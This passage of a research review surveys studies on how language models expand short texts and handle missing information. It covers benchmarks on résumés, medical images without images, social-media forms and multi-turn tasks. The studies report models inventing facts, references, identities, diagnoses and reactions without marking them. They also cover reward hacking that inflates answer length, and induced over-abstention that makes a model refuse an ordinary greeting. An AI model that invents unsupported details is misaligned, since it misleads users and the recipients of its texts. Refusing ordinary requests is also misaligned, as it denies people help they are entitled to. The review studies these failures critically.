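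They mention the references as an example of the model copying a writer's style. On that account, the model adds references to a text that already has some, much as it would keep up a formal tone. Another case from the same reading fits this explanation. One student wrote that GPS trackers can confuse self-driving cars into driving down stairs, without explaining how, and Llama 3.1's improved version didn't explain it either. So the model added material to essays that already had references but didn't expand a claim that plainly needed more. One case proves little, but this one counts somewhat against the idea that models look for gaps in a text and fill them.

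### Expanding summaries into full documents

*LCFO* (Costa-jussà, Andrews and colleagues at Meta, 2024) is a benchmark that tests expansion as well as summarising. Human writers cut documents of about 5,000 words to a fifth of their length, and three models then expanded the summaries back into full-length documents. Ten experienced analysts rated the 306 results from 0 to 10, with three ratings for each. GPT-4o-mini averaged 6.43, Llama 3.1 8B 4.80 and Llama 3.1 70B 4.47. These models are now old, and they worked from texts of around 1,000 words, so the scores are a baseline for expansion in general and provide little evidence about messages.

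Under the benchmark's instructions, raters gave expansions points for rich detail, and further points if the added details were "novel and original" while still fitting the main ideas. In the same benchmark's summarising task, raters took points off for any idea that the source document didn't contain. A made-up detail could therefore raise the score of an expansion but lower that of a summary.

Costa-jussà and colleagues left legal, political, news and encyclopaedia texts out of the human ratings of expansions because a model might hallucinate facts (state false or unsupported ones as if they were true). But they kept 25 scientific articles, along with the stories, book chapters and television scripts. GPT-4o-mini got its highest average rating, 7.69, on the scientific articles, compared with 5.00 on the scripts. The raters saw the summary and the expansion but not the original article,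 and they weren't asked whether the added methods or results were real. An expansion with fluent, detailed and entirely invented findings could therefore have scored very well.

The benchmark has about 15 questions on each document, and some of the answers appear only in the longer summaries. If a model expanded the shortest summary, those questions would show whether it had recovered the missing facts or invented others in their place. Costa-jussà and colleagues report no such results.

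### Counting unsupported claims in résumés

The most recent counts of unsupported claims come from résumés, which people usually ask a model to improve rather than lengthen. Takano (2026), in *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring*, wrote ten fictional résumés and paired each with two job advertisements. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved the résumé in each pair three times, following a prompt that neither encouraged nor prohibited additions. Gemini 3.5 Flash then compared the 60 outputs with the original résumés.

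Unsupported material appeared in 58 of the 60 résumés, with an average of 6.8 problems per résumé. Of the 408 problems, 237 were claims with no basis in the original. Another 57 were qualifications, tools or experience that Takano had listed beforehand as missing from the candidate's record. Together, these two groups average 4.9 invented claims per résumé. Most of the other problems were real claims that the model had inflated or otherwise altered.

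Takano left names and contact details out of the résumés for privacy, and the model made up an identity for the candidate in 6 of the 60 outputs. This is perhaps the clearest case of a model treating an input as incomplete. But a résumé has a standard place for a name, while a note like "Dentist moved to Thursday" has no standard place for the reason the appointment moved.

Some of the invented material came from the job advertisements. Each advertisement asked for one thing that the candidate lacked, and in a second set of runs with the same prompt, 47% of the improved résumés implied that the candidate had it. The model might have invented less without an advertisement to match, but nobody has run that comparison on these résumés.

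A newer model, Claude Fable 5, did somewhat better on 20 of the same tasks. It invented no identities and averaged 4.65 problems per résumé, but 18 of the 20 outputs still contained at least one problem. The sample is small, and the whole study used only ten fictional candidates. Takano checked 20 of the judge model's verdicts by hand and, after settling the disagreements, found 18 correct. Those checks covered only whether an output had any unsupported claims, so the number of claims per résumé is less certain.

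Indukuri and Agrawal (2026), in *Grounded Optimization*, found an average of between 2.48 and 5.36 problems per résumé when three smaller models rewrote 25 fictional résumés without safeguards. Most of the problems involved cloud-computing services. One rewrite replaced the Amazon tools a candidate had used with Microsoft's. Others listed software under jobs that had ended before the software was released.

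These counts aren't comparable with Takano's, because the job advertisements were designed to provoke errors and the software that looked for errors followed fixed rules. It could detect a change of employer, for instance, but not a made-up achievement such as cutting a delay by 90%, which Indukuri and Agrawal describe as one of the hardest inventions to spot. A low count may therefore mean only that the inventions were of a kind the software couldn't detect.

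Neither study shows what share of the models' additions was invented, because neither counted the harmless ones. They also don't show whether models invent more for sparse résumés than for full ones. Takano's ten résumés varied in how much information they held, but the published results don't compare them on that basis.

### Does "elaborate" license invention?

Counting invented material against a model may seem unfair when the user asked for a longer text. Expanding 10 words to 77 requires new material, and the user usually knows that the model has nothing else to work from, so the request can be seen as asking the model to invent.

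Inventing details is appropriate in fiction. Someone who asks a model to elaborate on a story about a lighthouse keeper wants details such as the weather and the keeper's past, and these can't be false. The new details still have to fit the old ones. In *LCFO*, raters of story expansions also took points off when a main idea was missing.

The argument is weaker for factual texts because a model can lengthen them by spelling out what they already contain. *Text2Arch* (2026), a project on drawing diagrams from written descriptions, had GPT-4o expand its source texts from about 200 words to 600 and told it to use "redundant clarification" instead of adding new details or facts. *DenMark* (2026), a test of text watermarks, includes a prompt that asks for a more detailed version of each sentence but forbids new facts, examples, numbers and names. The models may not have obeyed these prompts, and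 the birthday example from Adeola's similar rewrites shows that such failures happen. But a prompt can ask for a longer text without asking for new facts.

A model can also add things that are true. In plain-language medical summaries described in *PlainQAFact* (2025), annotators marked 44% of the sentences as added explanation, which no one could verify from the source document alone. Patients may need such explanation, for example to learn what an enzyme is. In *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), 50 people without medical training understood health research better from summaries that a model had tailored to their questions than from summaries by experts. They always read the experts' versions first, so practice may account for some of the difference. The researchers also found that tailoring can increase the risk of hallucination.

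Added claims need two separate checks: whether they could have come from the supplied brief, and whether they are correct. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), a benchmark on describing places, uses both. A correct neighbourhood name that is missing from the brief counts as recall, while an unfounded count of transport stations counts as hallucination. Someone who asks a model to elaborate on a report has good reason to want recall but not hallucination. A model has almost nothing to recall about a private message, so it can meet a request for more detail only with padding or invention.

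The wording of the request also affects how much a model invents. To produce unfaithful sentences on purpose, *TrueBrief* (2026) told a model to rephrase a sentence and to "feel free to enhance the sentence with relevant details or insights". Many people type something similar to improve an email, though they probably want livelier wording rather than invented details.

Permission can't fully explain the invention, because models also invent material when nobody has asked them to add any. They invented the essay references and the résumé identities when told to improve a text, and Abdulhai and colleagues report changes in meaning even when edits were limited to grammar. To test directly how much the request contributes, researchers could give a model the same short notes with "elaborate on this", "improve this" and "make this longer without adding facts", and count the invented claims under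 each.

Whether an invented detail is a fault depends mostly on who will believe it. A user may be happy for a model to make up a scheduling conflict as the reason for moving an appointment. But the recipient of the message has not agreed to the invention and will assume the sender really has a conflict.

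## What do models do when information really is missing?

A formal letter to Sam's school needs a surname and a time, and the eight-word message about the dentist contains neither. A model writing the letter can ask for them, leave marked blanks, decline to write it, or make them up. Researchers have measured how often models do some of these things, but mostly with factual questions, forms, documents and medical images, so their findings apply to messages only by analogy.

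Information can be missing from the request as well as from the source text. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems*, distinguish ambiguous instructions, such as "Make it better", from missing requirements and missing context. Someone who types "improve this" above a complete message hasn't said what counts as better, and a model may resolve the ambiguity by adding to the message. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) describes a model that fails to abstain as answering a different question from the one the user asked, one in which the model has filled in the missing details. On that account, a fluent letter with an invented surname is a good response to a different request, one that included the surname.

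### How often models ask

The clearest evidence of how models handle missing information comes from asking the same question with and without a detail needed to answer it. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) did this with 142 factual questions and five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For example, they changed a question about which tribe Geronimo led to "Of which tribe was this chief?"

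The models asked for the missing detail or declined to answer in 33.7% of cases, and this rate hardly varied between models. They answered the remaining 471 questions, but only 27 of those answers (5.7%) stated an assumption or mentioned the missing detail. Answers were wrong 39.1% of the time for the full questions and 52.0% of the time for the shortened ones.

Readers could not have spotted the guesses from their wording. About 27% of wrong answers to shortened questions contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might", compared with 22% of wrong answers to full questions. That difference is small enough to be due to chance.

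The 33.7% should be interpreted with caution. The models were told to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged them from asking questions. The two human raters also marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, and a later, AI-assisted review relabeled nearly all the replies now counted as asking or declining. The correction looks right, since a reply that only asks which team the user means is not an answer, but it shows how much such rates depend on the scoring rules.

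Older models asked for clarification much less often. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 575 questions with more than one reasonable answer, such as "Who played Annie?", where the answer depends on the film. Even the models that asked most often did so only about 5% of the time. Adding Wikipedia passages to the question made them ask even less often.

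When Su and Cardie asked the same models to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most correctly identified well over half of the ambiguous ones. They conclude that models can often detect ambiguity without showing it. That conclusion is probably too generous, because most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous. A model that labels nearly every question ambiguous will catch most of the ambiguous ones, even if it is poor at distinguishing them from clear ones.

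Models that carry out longer tasks differ widely in how often they ask for missing information. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models simulated office tasks with information removed, along with a tool for questioning the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its 100 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came about halfway through, after the model had taken many steps without the answer.

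### One question, three answer formats

The answer format can also affect whether a model reports that information is missing. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave thirteen models the same inputs and the same question, and changed only the format of the answer. Each input was a social media post with counts of likes and replies, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply. Usman asked how people had reacted, which nobody could know from the counts.

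In the first format, the model wrote two to four sentences of prose. In the second, it filled in a form in JSON, a text format with named fields that software can read, and it could mark any field as "insufficient evidence" or leave it empty. The third was a similar form without those options, and it required a sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative reaction. Any concrete entry had to be invented, so a simple program could score the forms. Another model judged the prose.

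The table shows the percentage of outputs with invented reactions. Each figure is based on 40 trials, except those for Opus's two forms, which are based on 53.

| Model | Prose | Form with an "insufficient evidence" option | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
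| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Seven other open-weight models | 82–100 | 98–100 | 100 |

GPT-5.5 gives the clearest result. When it answered in prose, 98% of its responses stated that it had no replies to go on, but when it had to fill in required fields, it invented a reaction in all 40 trials. In one case it described opinion as "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had not been given.

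Usman's conclusion that the form itself causes hallucination fits GPT-5.5, but most of the other models were already inventing reactions in prose, so the form could add little. Haiku and Opus were exceptions and usually refused to complete the required form. Haiku explained in prose every time why it couldn't fill in the fields honestly, and Opus broke the format in 39 of 53 trials. Software expecting a completed form would treat those honest replies as errors.

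The "insufficient evidence" option mainly helped the models that were already careful. GPT-5.5 used it every time and Opus in 91% of trials, but Sonnet used it in only 10%. Among the nine open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B used it in 40% of trials and the other eight rarely or never did, so Usman's summary that all nine ignored it is not quite right.

In a further test, Usman restricted the words that five open-weight models could produce so that they had to return a valid form, but still allowed "insufficient evidence" or an empty field. In about 200 trials, no model used either option for the sentiment, the themes or the representative reaction. Two models did so a total of twelve times for the level of controversy, on forms whose other fields already held invented answers. Usman takes this as a sign that the models were declining to give up an answer, but twelve uses by two models are weak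 evidence for any motive.

Direct instructions reduced invention in prose but mostly failed in forms. In an earlier version of the task, telling models not to infer sentiment, and to say when they had no data, cut invention in prose from 39% to 4%. With required fields, the same instruction had no effect on GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B or either Gemma model. Phi-4 went from inventing every time to returning empty fields every time, while Opus avoided invention with or without the instruction. Each model had only ten trials, but the results were so lopsided that a larger sample would probably give similar ones.

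Usman also tried 20 customer-support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 again invented nothing when it answered in prose or had the "insufficient evidence" option, but it invented something for every ticket when the fields were required. It picked a mood for the customer in all 20, apparently inferring "frustrated" from details such as a high priority and three earlier contacts. It invented complaints in only three, and never invented a quotation. The mood field accepted only moods, but the quotation field accepted any text, so the model could write that no quotation was available.

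The Claude models invented nothing about the customers in any format, even though Sonnet had invented reactions to 90% or more of the posts. So a model that doesn't invent one kind of missing information may still invent another. An ordinary message is more like the quotation field than the mood field, because it always has room for a placeholder such as "[surname]" or "time to be confirmed". But many models invented reactions in prose, where they also had room to note that the information was missing.

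### Missing articles and missing images

Models also carry on when a whole document is missing. In *Beyond Facts*, Hao, Yu and You (2025) built tasks that needed three pieces of material, removed one, and checked whether the model noticed. They call the resulting errors *intent hallucination*, because the model responds to something other than what the user asked. Across seven models from 2024 and three kinds of task, only 4 to 29% of responses were free of such errors.

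One task was to explain how a first article contradicted a second and was supported by a third. The third article was missing, but GPT-4o made up a summary of it and explained how it supported the first. Some models called the article hypothetical before using it, which at least warns the reader.

In other cases, the model changed the task. GPT-4o was asked to assess how well a response answered a question, but the question had been removed. It instead assessed how well the response summarised the accompanying article. This kind of failure is harder to notice because every statement in the assessment may be true.

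These rates may not apply to short texts, because the inputs contained several news articles and a gap is easier to overlook in a long input than in an eight-word one. GPT-4o did the grading, and humans checked its scores only on a different part of the benchmark, where no information was missing. Two of the detailed tables also appear to have their captions swapped, so the breakdown by type of error is less reliable than the overall finding.

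More recent models make similar errors with images. Vohra (2026), in *Hearsay*, asked GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to describe a chest X-ray, a brain scan or a picture of a mole and give a diagnosis, but never attached an image. The prompt wrongly stated that one was attached, and most versions also gave the patient's age, sex and race. The models replied on a form that let them leave the diagnosis empty, so they could always complete it honestly.

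The models gave a diagnosis in about 18% of some 11,700 responses and declined in the rest, according to *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026), an account from Carnegie Mellon University, where Vohra is a student. Vohra's breakdown implies that the rate varied widely among the three models, with GPT-5.4 giving a diagnosis in roughly half of its responses, Claude in about 4% and Gemini in around 1% or fewer.

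Claude and GPT-5.4 were more likely to invent a diagnosis when the prompt included a few details about the patient. Claude declined every time when the prompt about a mole said nothing about the patient. When the prompt added that the patient was a 65-year-old white man, Claude diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 responses. Replacing "skin mole" with "skin lesion" in that prompt made Claude decline every time again. GPT-5.4 also gave far fewer diagnoses without personal details, in 11% of responses about X-rays and 19% of those about moles.

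So the shortest prompts in this experiment led to the least invention, probably because an age and a race give a model something from which to guess a diagnosis, while a bare request gives it nothing. The Wikipedia passages in Su and Cardie's study may have similarly made questions look answerable. If so, how much a model invents depends partly on whether the input suggests a plausible answer, and a short text can do that as easily as a long one. For example, "Dentist moved to Thursday" suggests several plausible reasons for the change.

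In 62 of the 94 melanoma responses, Claude's explanation mentioned the missing image, but the diagnosis field still named the disease. Someone reading only the explanation would have thought the model had declined. In *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026), which used 60 Italian medical exam questions with blank images, a model pointed out the blank on 35 of them but abstained on only four to six. Answering is easier to defend there, because the written case description can be enough for a correct diagnosis.

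### Early guesses that persist

People often supply details over several messages, and a model's early guess can persist even after a later message corrects it. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested this by splitting complete instructions into pieces and revealing them one message at a time. In one example, the user first asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages reveal that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that two melt every 15 minutes and that the target is 60.

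Across 15 models and six tasks, scores were on average 39% lower when an instruction was split over several messages than when it was given all at once. When the models received the same pieces together as a list, they kept about 95% of their original score, so the rewording was not the main problem. In a smaller test with two models, splitting an instruction into just two messages was enough to lower performance.

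Laban and colleagues blame early assumptions. In the coding and maths tasks, conversations scored 30.9 out of 100 on average when the model first attempted an answer in the opening fifth, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. Part of this gap may come from how the researchers measured it. A conversation ended as soon as the model answered correctly, so a correct first answer would count as coming at the end, however few messages came before it.

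Answer length gives better evidence that guesses persist. In three of the four tasks measured, the model's first answer was about as long as its answer to the complete instruction, but later answers kept growing. Final answers in the four tasks were 20 to 300% longer than answers to the complete instruction. Even correct programs were 27% longer than correct ones written from complete instructions. Laban and colleagues suggest that the models added each new requirement without removing their earlier assumptions.

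The same thing could happen to the dentist message. If the first draft says "my dentist appointment" and the parent replies only with the time, the second draft will probably have the right time but still say "my". The parent has no reason to correct a word they didn't write and may not have noticed.

Newer models have the same difficulty. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) repeated four of the tasks with GPT-5.2, whose average score fell from about 91% to 48.5%. (The paper gives the first figure as 92.7%, but the four task scores average 91.1%.) They argue that early guessing is a rational result of training models to be helpful, and that a larger model can't recover details the user never gave.

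That argument explains the first guess better than it explains the final score, because the user has supplied everything by the end of the conversation. In Liu and colleagues' own experiment, a second model used general rules drawn from earlier failures to rewrite the conversation as one complete request. This raised GPT-5.2's score to 72.6% without any new facts from the user. Much of the loss therefore came from how GPT-5.2 handled the facts it already had.

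The number of messages alone doesn't seem to be the cause. In *Is Length Really A Liability?*, Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026) asked three small models 999 yes-or-no questions at the end of conversations of up to 21 turns. As the conversations got longer, accuracy held steady or improved in nearly every condition. The exception was one model whose accuracy fell when the earlier messages pushed it towards the wrong answer.

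### When nothing is missing

All of these experiments remove information the task needs, and therefore don't test how models handle texts that are brief but complete. Models could often invent missing information without adding to complete messages, so high rates of invention in *PhantomFill* or *Hearsay* are not evidence that models treat short texts as incomplete.

The two errors may still be connected. If a model treats a complete short text as incomplete, the results above suggest that it would often fill the supposed gap without asking or marking what it added, because many models do this when information really is missing. The user would then receive a longer message with no sign of which details were guesses.

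Testing whether models add to complete texts requires both complete and incomplete inputs, which some benchmarks include. According to *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), AbstentionBench, a collection of test questions, pairs unanswerable questions with answerable ones so that a model can't score well by always abstaining. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) goes further by creating each unsolvable puzzle from a solvable one with a single deletion, which leaves little else to explain a difference in behaviour. Neither design has an equivalent for short messages.

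When Usman supplied transcripts of the support calls, GPT-5.5 and all three Claude models filled in every field correctly, so the refusals were due to the missing transcripts, not a general reluctance. When Su and Cardie asked models about ambiguity, most found it in many questions that had only one meaning. This is the closest these studies come to a model treating a complete input as incomplete, but the same models almost never mentioned ambiguity unless asked.

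Making models more alert to missing information can also make them treat complete requests as incomplete. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, report that with prompting alone, models either asked for clarification on every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing detail. They propose training that rewards models for asking only when clarification is needed.

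*Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with short texts. The researchers altered the internal activity of several models to make them more likely to abstain. Abstention rose to 88–98% on questions that were ambiguous, subjective or about recent events. But it also rose from 8–14% to 64–90% on 50 short conversational openers that gave no reason to abstain. One model normally answered "Hey man, what's up?" with a friendly reply, but after the change it responded that there was no previous conversation or context.

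## Why might a model treat a short text as unfinished?

At least four things could explain why a model expands an eight-word message about a dentist to forty words. The model may have learned how long such messages usually are. Preference training may have rewarded longer answers. A request to "improve" or "elaborate" may suggest that the text lacks something. Or the model may have so few facts that it invents plausible ones to fill the space. Only the third explanation involves anything like a judgement that the text is unfinished.

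### Learned lengths

A language model learns when to stop in the same way as it learns which word comes next. Training texts end with a special marker, and the model predicts that marker like any other token. Let h<sub>t</sub> be the probability that a text stops right after token t, given that it has got that far. The probability that the text has exactly n tokens is then

P(length = n) = (1 − h<sub>1</sub>)(1 − h<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − h<sub>n−1</sub>) × h<sub>n</sub>

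The probability that a model ends a text at a given point depends on the text so far. Few polite emails stop after "The dentist appointment has moved to Thursday", so a model writing one would probably give the end marker a low probability there and produce another sentence. Emails often give a reason for the change at that point, so the model may invent one. No step in the calculation checks whether the message was already complete.

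If models expand short texts because they have learned how long each kind of text usually is, they should add more to the same eight words in a formal email than in a text message. They should also shorten texts that are long for their kind, as happened with the student essays in *CLEAR*. Base models should show the effect too, since they learn from the same texts.

There is good evidence that training data affects output length. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (DatologyAI, 2026) compares models trained to answer questions about images, using either a standard dataset or a more concise selection from it, with everything else kept the same. The reported costs and accuracy scores for the largest models imply that the one trained on the standard data wrote nearly twice as many tokens per answer. The concise data also raised accuracy by 14 percentage points, so it must have differed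 in more than length. DatologyAI is a data-curation company and made the concise selection itself, so it has an interest in the result. The study also didn't test how the models rewrite a text.

### Units that track length

Researchers have found parts of models that carry information about length. In *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025) had models from the Llama, Phi-3 and Qwen-2.5 families shorten single sentences. They recorded the models' internal activity at each token and trained a small network to predict from it how many tokens the model had written so far.

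For a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the predictions were very accurate. Using one part of the model's second layer, the small network reached an R² of 0.95 when the prompt said nothing about length and 0.99 when it specified a length. (R² is the share of variation that a prediction accounts for, so 1 is perfect.)

Moon and colleagues then changed the activity of the units that best predicted position. Negative multipliers made the summaries longer. Positive multipliers made them shorter only when the prompt gave detailed length information. The summaries kept their main content, so length seems to be partly separable from meaning inside these models.

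Evidence that a model tracks how many tokens it has written makes it more plausible that the model could lengthen a message without assessing what the message lacks. But this count is not a target for how many tokens to write. Moon and colleagues studied a model shortening sentences, and they didn't look for units that respond to incomplete texts.

### Training models to enlarge their own answers

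Developers can also change typical lengths deliberately. In *Language models can self-lengthen to generate long texts*, Quan, Tang and colleagues (2024) began by testing four models, which struggled to write more than 2,000 words even when the prompt asked for more. The researchers attribute this to the short answers in the data that developers use after the base stage. This is in effect the learned-lengths explanation applied to long texts.

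The Self-Lengthen method uses two copies of a model, called the Generator and the Extender. The Generator answers a prompt. The Extender expands the first half of the answer, then uses most of that expanded half as a guide while expanding the rest. The result is about twice as long as the original answer. Both copies then train on the longer answers, and the cycle repeats.

The Extender gets only half the answer at first because a model can expand a short input by a larger factor. If it got the whole answer, it would reach its usual maximum length. The ratio of output length to input length therefore falls as the input grows, as in the straight-line formula with a fixed addition.

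Two filters favour longer text. One rejects any expansion that isn't at least 20% longer than the original. The other discards each answer with a probability of 2(1 − r)³, where r is the answer's rank by length, from 0 for the shortest to 1 for the longest. This removes all of the shortest fifth, a quarter of answers of median length and almost none of the longest.

Before training the Extender, Quan and colleagues randomly delete 15% of the lines from each original answer but leave the longer target version intact, so that the Extender learns to complete "critical missing information". This comes very close to teaching a model that texts are unfinished, because the shortened answers really are incomplete and the Extender has to produce material it can't see. Where the missing lines can't be worked out from the rest, the Extender is in effect trained to invent plausible content.

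The Qwen team built Self-Lengthen into its Qwen2.5 models and raised their maximum output from about 1,000 words to 8,000. But the Extender mainly produces training data. The final model learns from prompts paired with long answers, and many of those prompts specify the length. It may therefore learn to write at length on request without learning to fill gaps in short messages. Quan and colleagues didn't test this, and their method can't explain the behaviour of models trained without a similar one.

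### How a rater's bias becomes a model's habit

Preference training can turn a slight liking for longer answers into a strong tendency to write them. Suppose that raters compare pairs of equally good answers and choose the longer one 55% of the time. (The number is made up.)

Developers then train a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score r, to predict the raters' choices. A standard formula for this, the Bradley–Terry model, is

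P(raters choose A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(r(A) − r(B))</sup>)

To predict 55%, the reward model has to score the longer answer about 0.2 higher. The raters' choices alone don't show whether they preferred the length or the quality, so the reward model can give higher scores for length itself.

Finally, developers adjust the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the ideal result of this training:

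π(y | x) ∝ π<sub>ref</sub>(y | x) × e<sup>r(x, y)/β</sup>

Here π<sub>ref</sub> is the probability that the original model gives answer y to prompt x, π is the probability after training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the two answers were equally likely before training and β is 0.1, the longer one becomes e<sup>0.2/0.1</sup>, or about 7.4, times as likely as the shorter one. A 55:45 preference among raters thus becomes an 88:12 preference in the model. Real training stops short of this ideal but moves the model in the same direction.

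Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation, which makes the chosen answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that this training also encourages verbosity if the chosen answers are systematically longer. One remedy is to score each answer by its average log-probability per token instead of the total, so that the number of tokens matters less.

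The best-known early evidence comes from *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal and colleagues, 2023). According to DatologyAI's summary, a reward based only on length reproduced most of chat models' improvement from preference training.

### Length bias in 2026

Preference training often makes answers longer, sometimes much longer, but it doesn't have to. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), a standard method doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. A corrected method raised the model's score on that benchmark from 77.2 to 92.8 while adding only seven tokens to the average answer.

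Reward models no longer all favour length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five of them school maths problems, each with an incorrect answer and a correct one. The correct answer came in a concise version of about 171 words and a padded version of about 477. An unbiased model should choose both versions equally often. The oldest model chose the correct answer much more often when it was padded, which is the classic length bias. Several of the newest chose it less often when it was padded, and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a padded right one. Fein and colleagues think that efforts to remove length bias from the training data had overcorrected it.

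A newer source of pressure is the rubric, a checklist that a model uses to grade answers during training. Most items in a typical rubric reward the presence of something, such as a warning or an example, and a few penalise faults. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that average answer length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training, and from 2,067 to 3,444 on a set of health questions. Longer answers satisfied more of the items that reward presence, but length had almost no relationship with the items that penalise faults. The researchers note that these correlations don't establish a cause.

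The likely mechanism, described in a grading prompt in *Eat Your Precision* (2026), is that every extra sentence might earn an answer another point, while breaking one of the few rules against faults carries only a small penalty. The prompt instructs the grader to raise that penalty until it at least cancels what the answer could gain by adding more.

In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six judges rewarded answers for the number of criteria they met, not for their length. Longer answers to the same question scored higher with all six, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. But one family of models wrote answers of about 230 characters and another wrote about 520, and their average scores were almost identical (0.875 and 0.868).

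The findings are compatible, because a judge that ignores length can still train a model to add details. Suppose a rubric for polite messages awards a point for giving a reason. "Because of a scheduling conflict" would earn that point even if the model had invented it, unless the judge also checked the message against the source text.

Penalising length directly can create other problems. Lamparth and colleagues subtracted points for every token while training a small Llama model. Its answers became shorter, but they also expressed more confidence and were less accurate on open-ended factual questions. The same training without the penalty did not change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty was responsible. A model trained this way might write a 15-word message about the dentist that still includes an invented time.

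Almost all of this evidence concerns answers to questions. People who ask questions often benefit from fuller answers, and models may carry the habit of giving them over to rewriting, but these studies didn't test that. A general reward for length can't by itself explain why Llama 3.1 shortened long essays in *CLEAR*, since such a reward should lengthen those too. But it could explain why a model adds more to short texts than we would expect from learned lengths alone.

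### What "improve" implies

A request can suggest that a text is lacking even when the text is fine. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher H. P. Grice described how people convey more than they literally state. In his example, someone asks how a friend is getting on in a new job at a bank, and hears that the friend likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The listener assumes the speaker is being cooperative, looks for a reason to mention prison, and may conclude that the friend is the sort of person who would be tempted to steal.

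Grice traces such inferences to maxims that people generally expect one another to follow. The first of his two maxims of quantity is "Make your contribution as informative as is required", and the second is not to make it more informative than that. If someone is helping to mend a car and the job needs four screws, Grice expects them to hand over four, not two or six.

A user who asks a model to improve a text presumably thinks it falls short in some way. If the text has eight words and no spelling mistakes, the most obvious problem may be its brevity. A user who asks the model to "elaborate" suggests this openly. A model could learn to respond by adding material from human conversations and editing examples, without reasoning about anyone's intentions.

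Under the same maxims, the result is flawed because what is "required" depends on the purpose of the exchange and what the reader already knows. The model doesn't share the reader's knowledge of Sam, so it may add details a stranger would need.

Grice also has a maxim of quality, which forbids saying anything "for which you lack adequate evidence". He recognises that this can clash with the demand for enough information, and a request to elaborate on a private note creates this clash. Grice suggests that the rule against saying what one believes is false matters more than most of the other maxims, and he would judge a long-winded speaker less harshly than a dishonest one. By that standard, padding is a lesser fault than inventing a reason.

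An unnecessary detail can mislead even when it is true because, as Grice points out, listeners may assume it was included for a particular reason. A reader might take a mention of a scheduling conflict as an apology, or as a sign that the sender expects an objection.

If the request causes the expansion, a model should expand a text most when told to elaborate, less when told to improve it, and not at all when told to correct its spelling. Adding "this message is complete" should also reduce the expansion. No published experiment appears to have tested this with short, complete texts, and the indirect evidence is mixed. GPT-5.5 barely changed the length of abstracts when Wu and colleagues told it to add nothing. But when a model adds claims during a grammar-only edit, an implied gap in the text doesn't fully explain the additions.

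### Little to go on

Models sometimes write long replies when the user has supplied almost nothing. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) sent 76 chat models 60 nearly empty messages, such as "help", "ok" or a row of dots. They compared each reply's length with that of a minimal one, such as "Could you clarify your question?" The median reply from GPT-3.5 Turbo was 18 characters longer than the minimum, and the median from GPT-5.2 was 190 longer.

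Borisov and colleagues describe several models as filling the vacuum, and attribute this to habits learned after pretraining rather than a lack of knowledge. That may be right, but they tested no base models, so they couldn't tell whether the habits were already there. They also measured the length of the responses, not their content, so the extra 190 characters, about 35 words, could be a friendly request for clarification with a few suggestions. Newer models were only slightly wordier across the whole benchmark, which also includes factual and coding questions, and release date accounted for about 4% of the variation.

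A study of image descriptions comes closer to explaining why models invent the added material. Models tend to mention more objects that aren't in the image towards the end of a long description. A common explanation is that errors build up as the text gets longer. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) used 500 photographs and three older models to test whether the material available to the model also matters.

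They recorded how far into each description an invented object appeared, as a fraction of the description's length. Then they either cropped the photographs to about a third of their area, or added two sentences describing the photograph to the prompt and asked for other details. In both cases, invented objects appeared earlier, and they appeared earlier still as more description was added.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that models start to invent when they run out of things they can recognise, not because of length itself. On their account, the models try to give a complete and coherent description without repeating themselves. Cropping leaves fewer things to recognise, and the added sentences already cover some of them.

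The experiment is good evidence that the available material matters, but it doesn't rule out an effect of length. Inventions appearing earlier in a description doesn't mean there are more of them, and a position measured as a fraction of the description can shift if the description becomes longer or shorter. The inventions weren't random, though, because the models often invented the same objects. When they described each photograph under five different prompts, only about 30% of the invented objects appeared under just one prompt. Similarly, several models might invent a scheduling conflict to explain a moved appointment.

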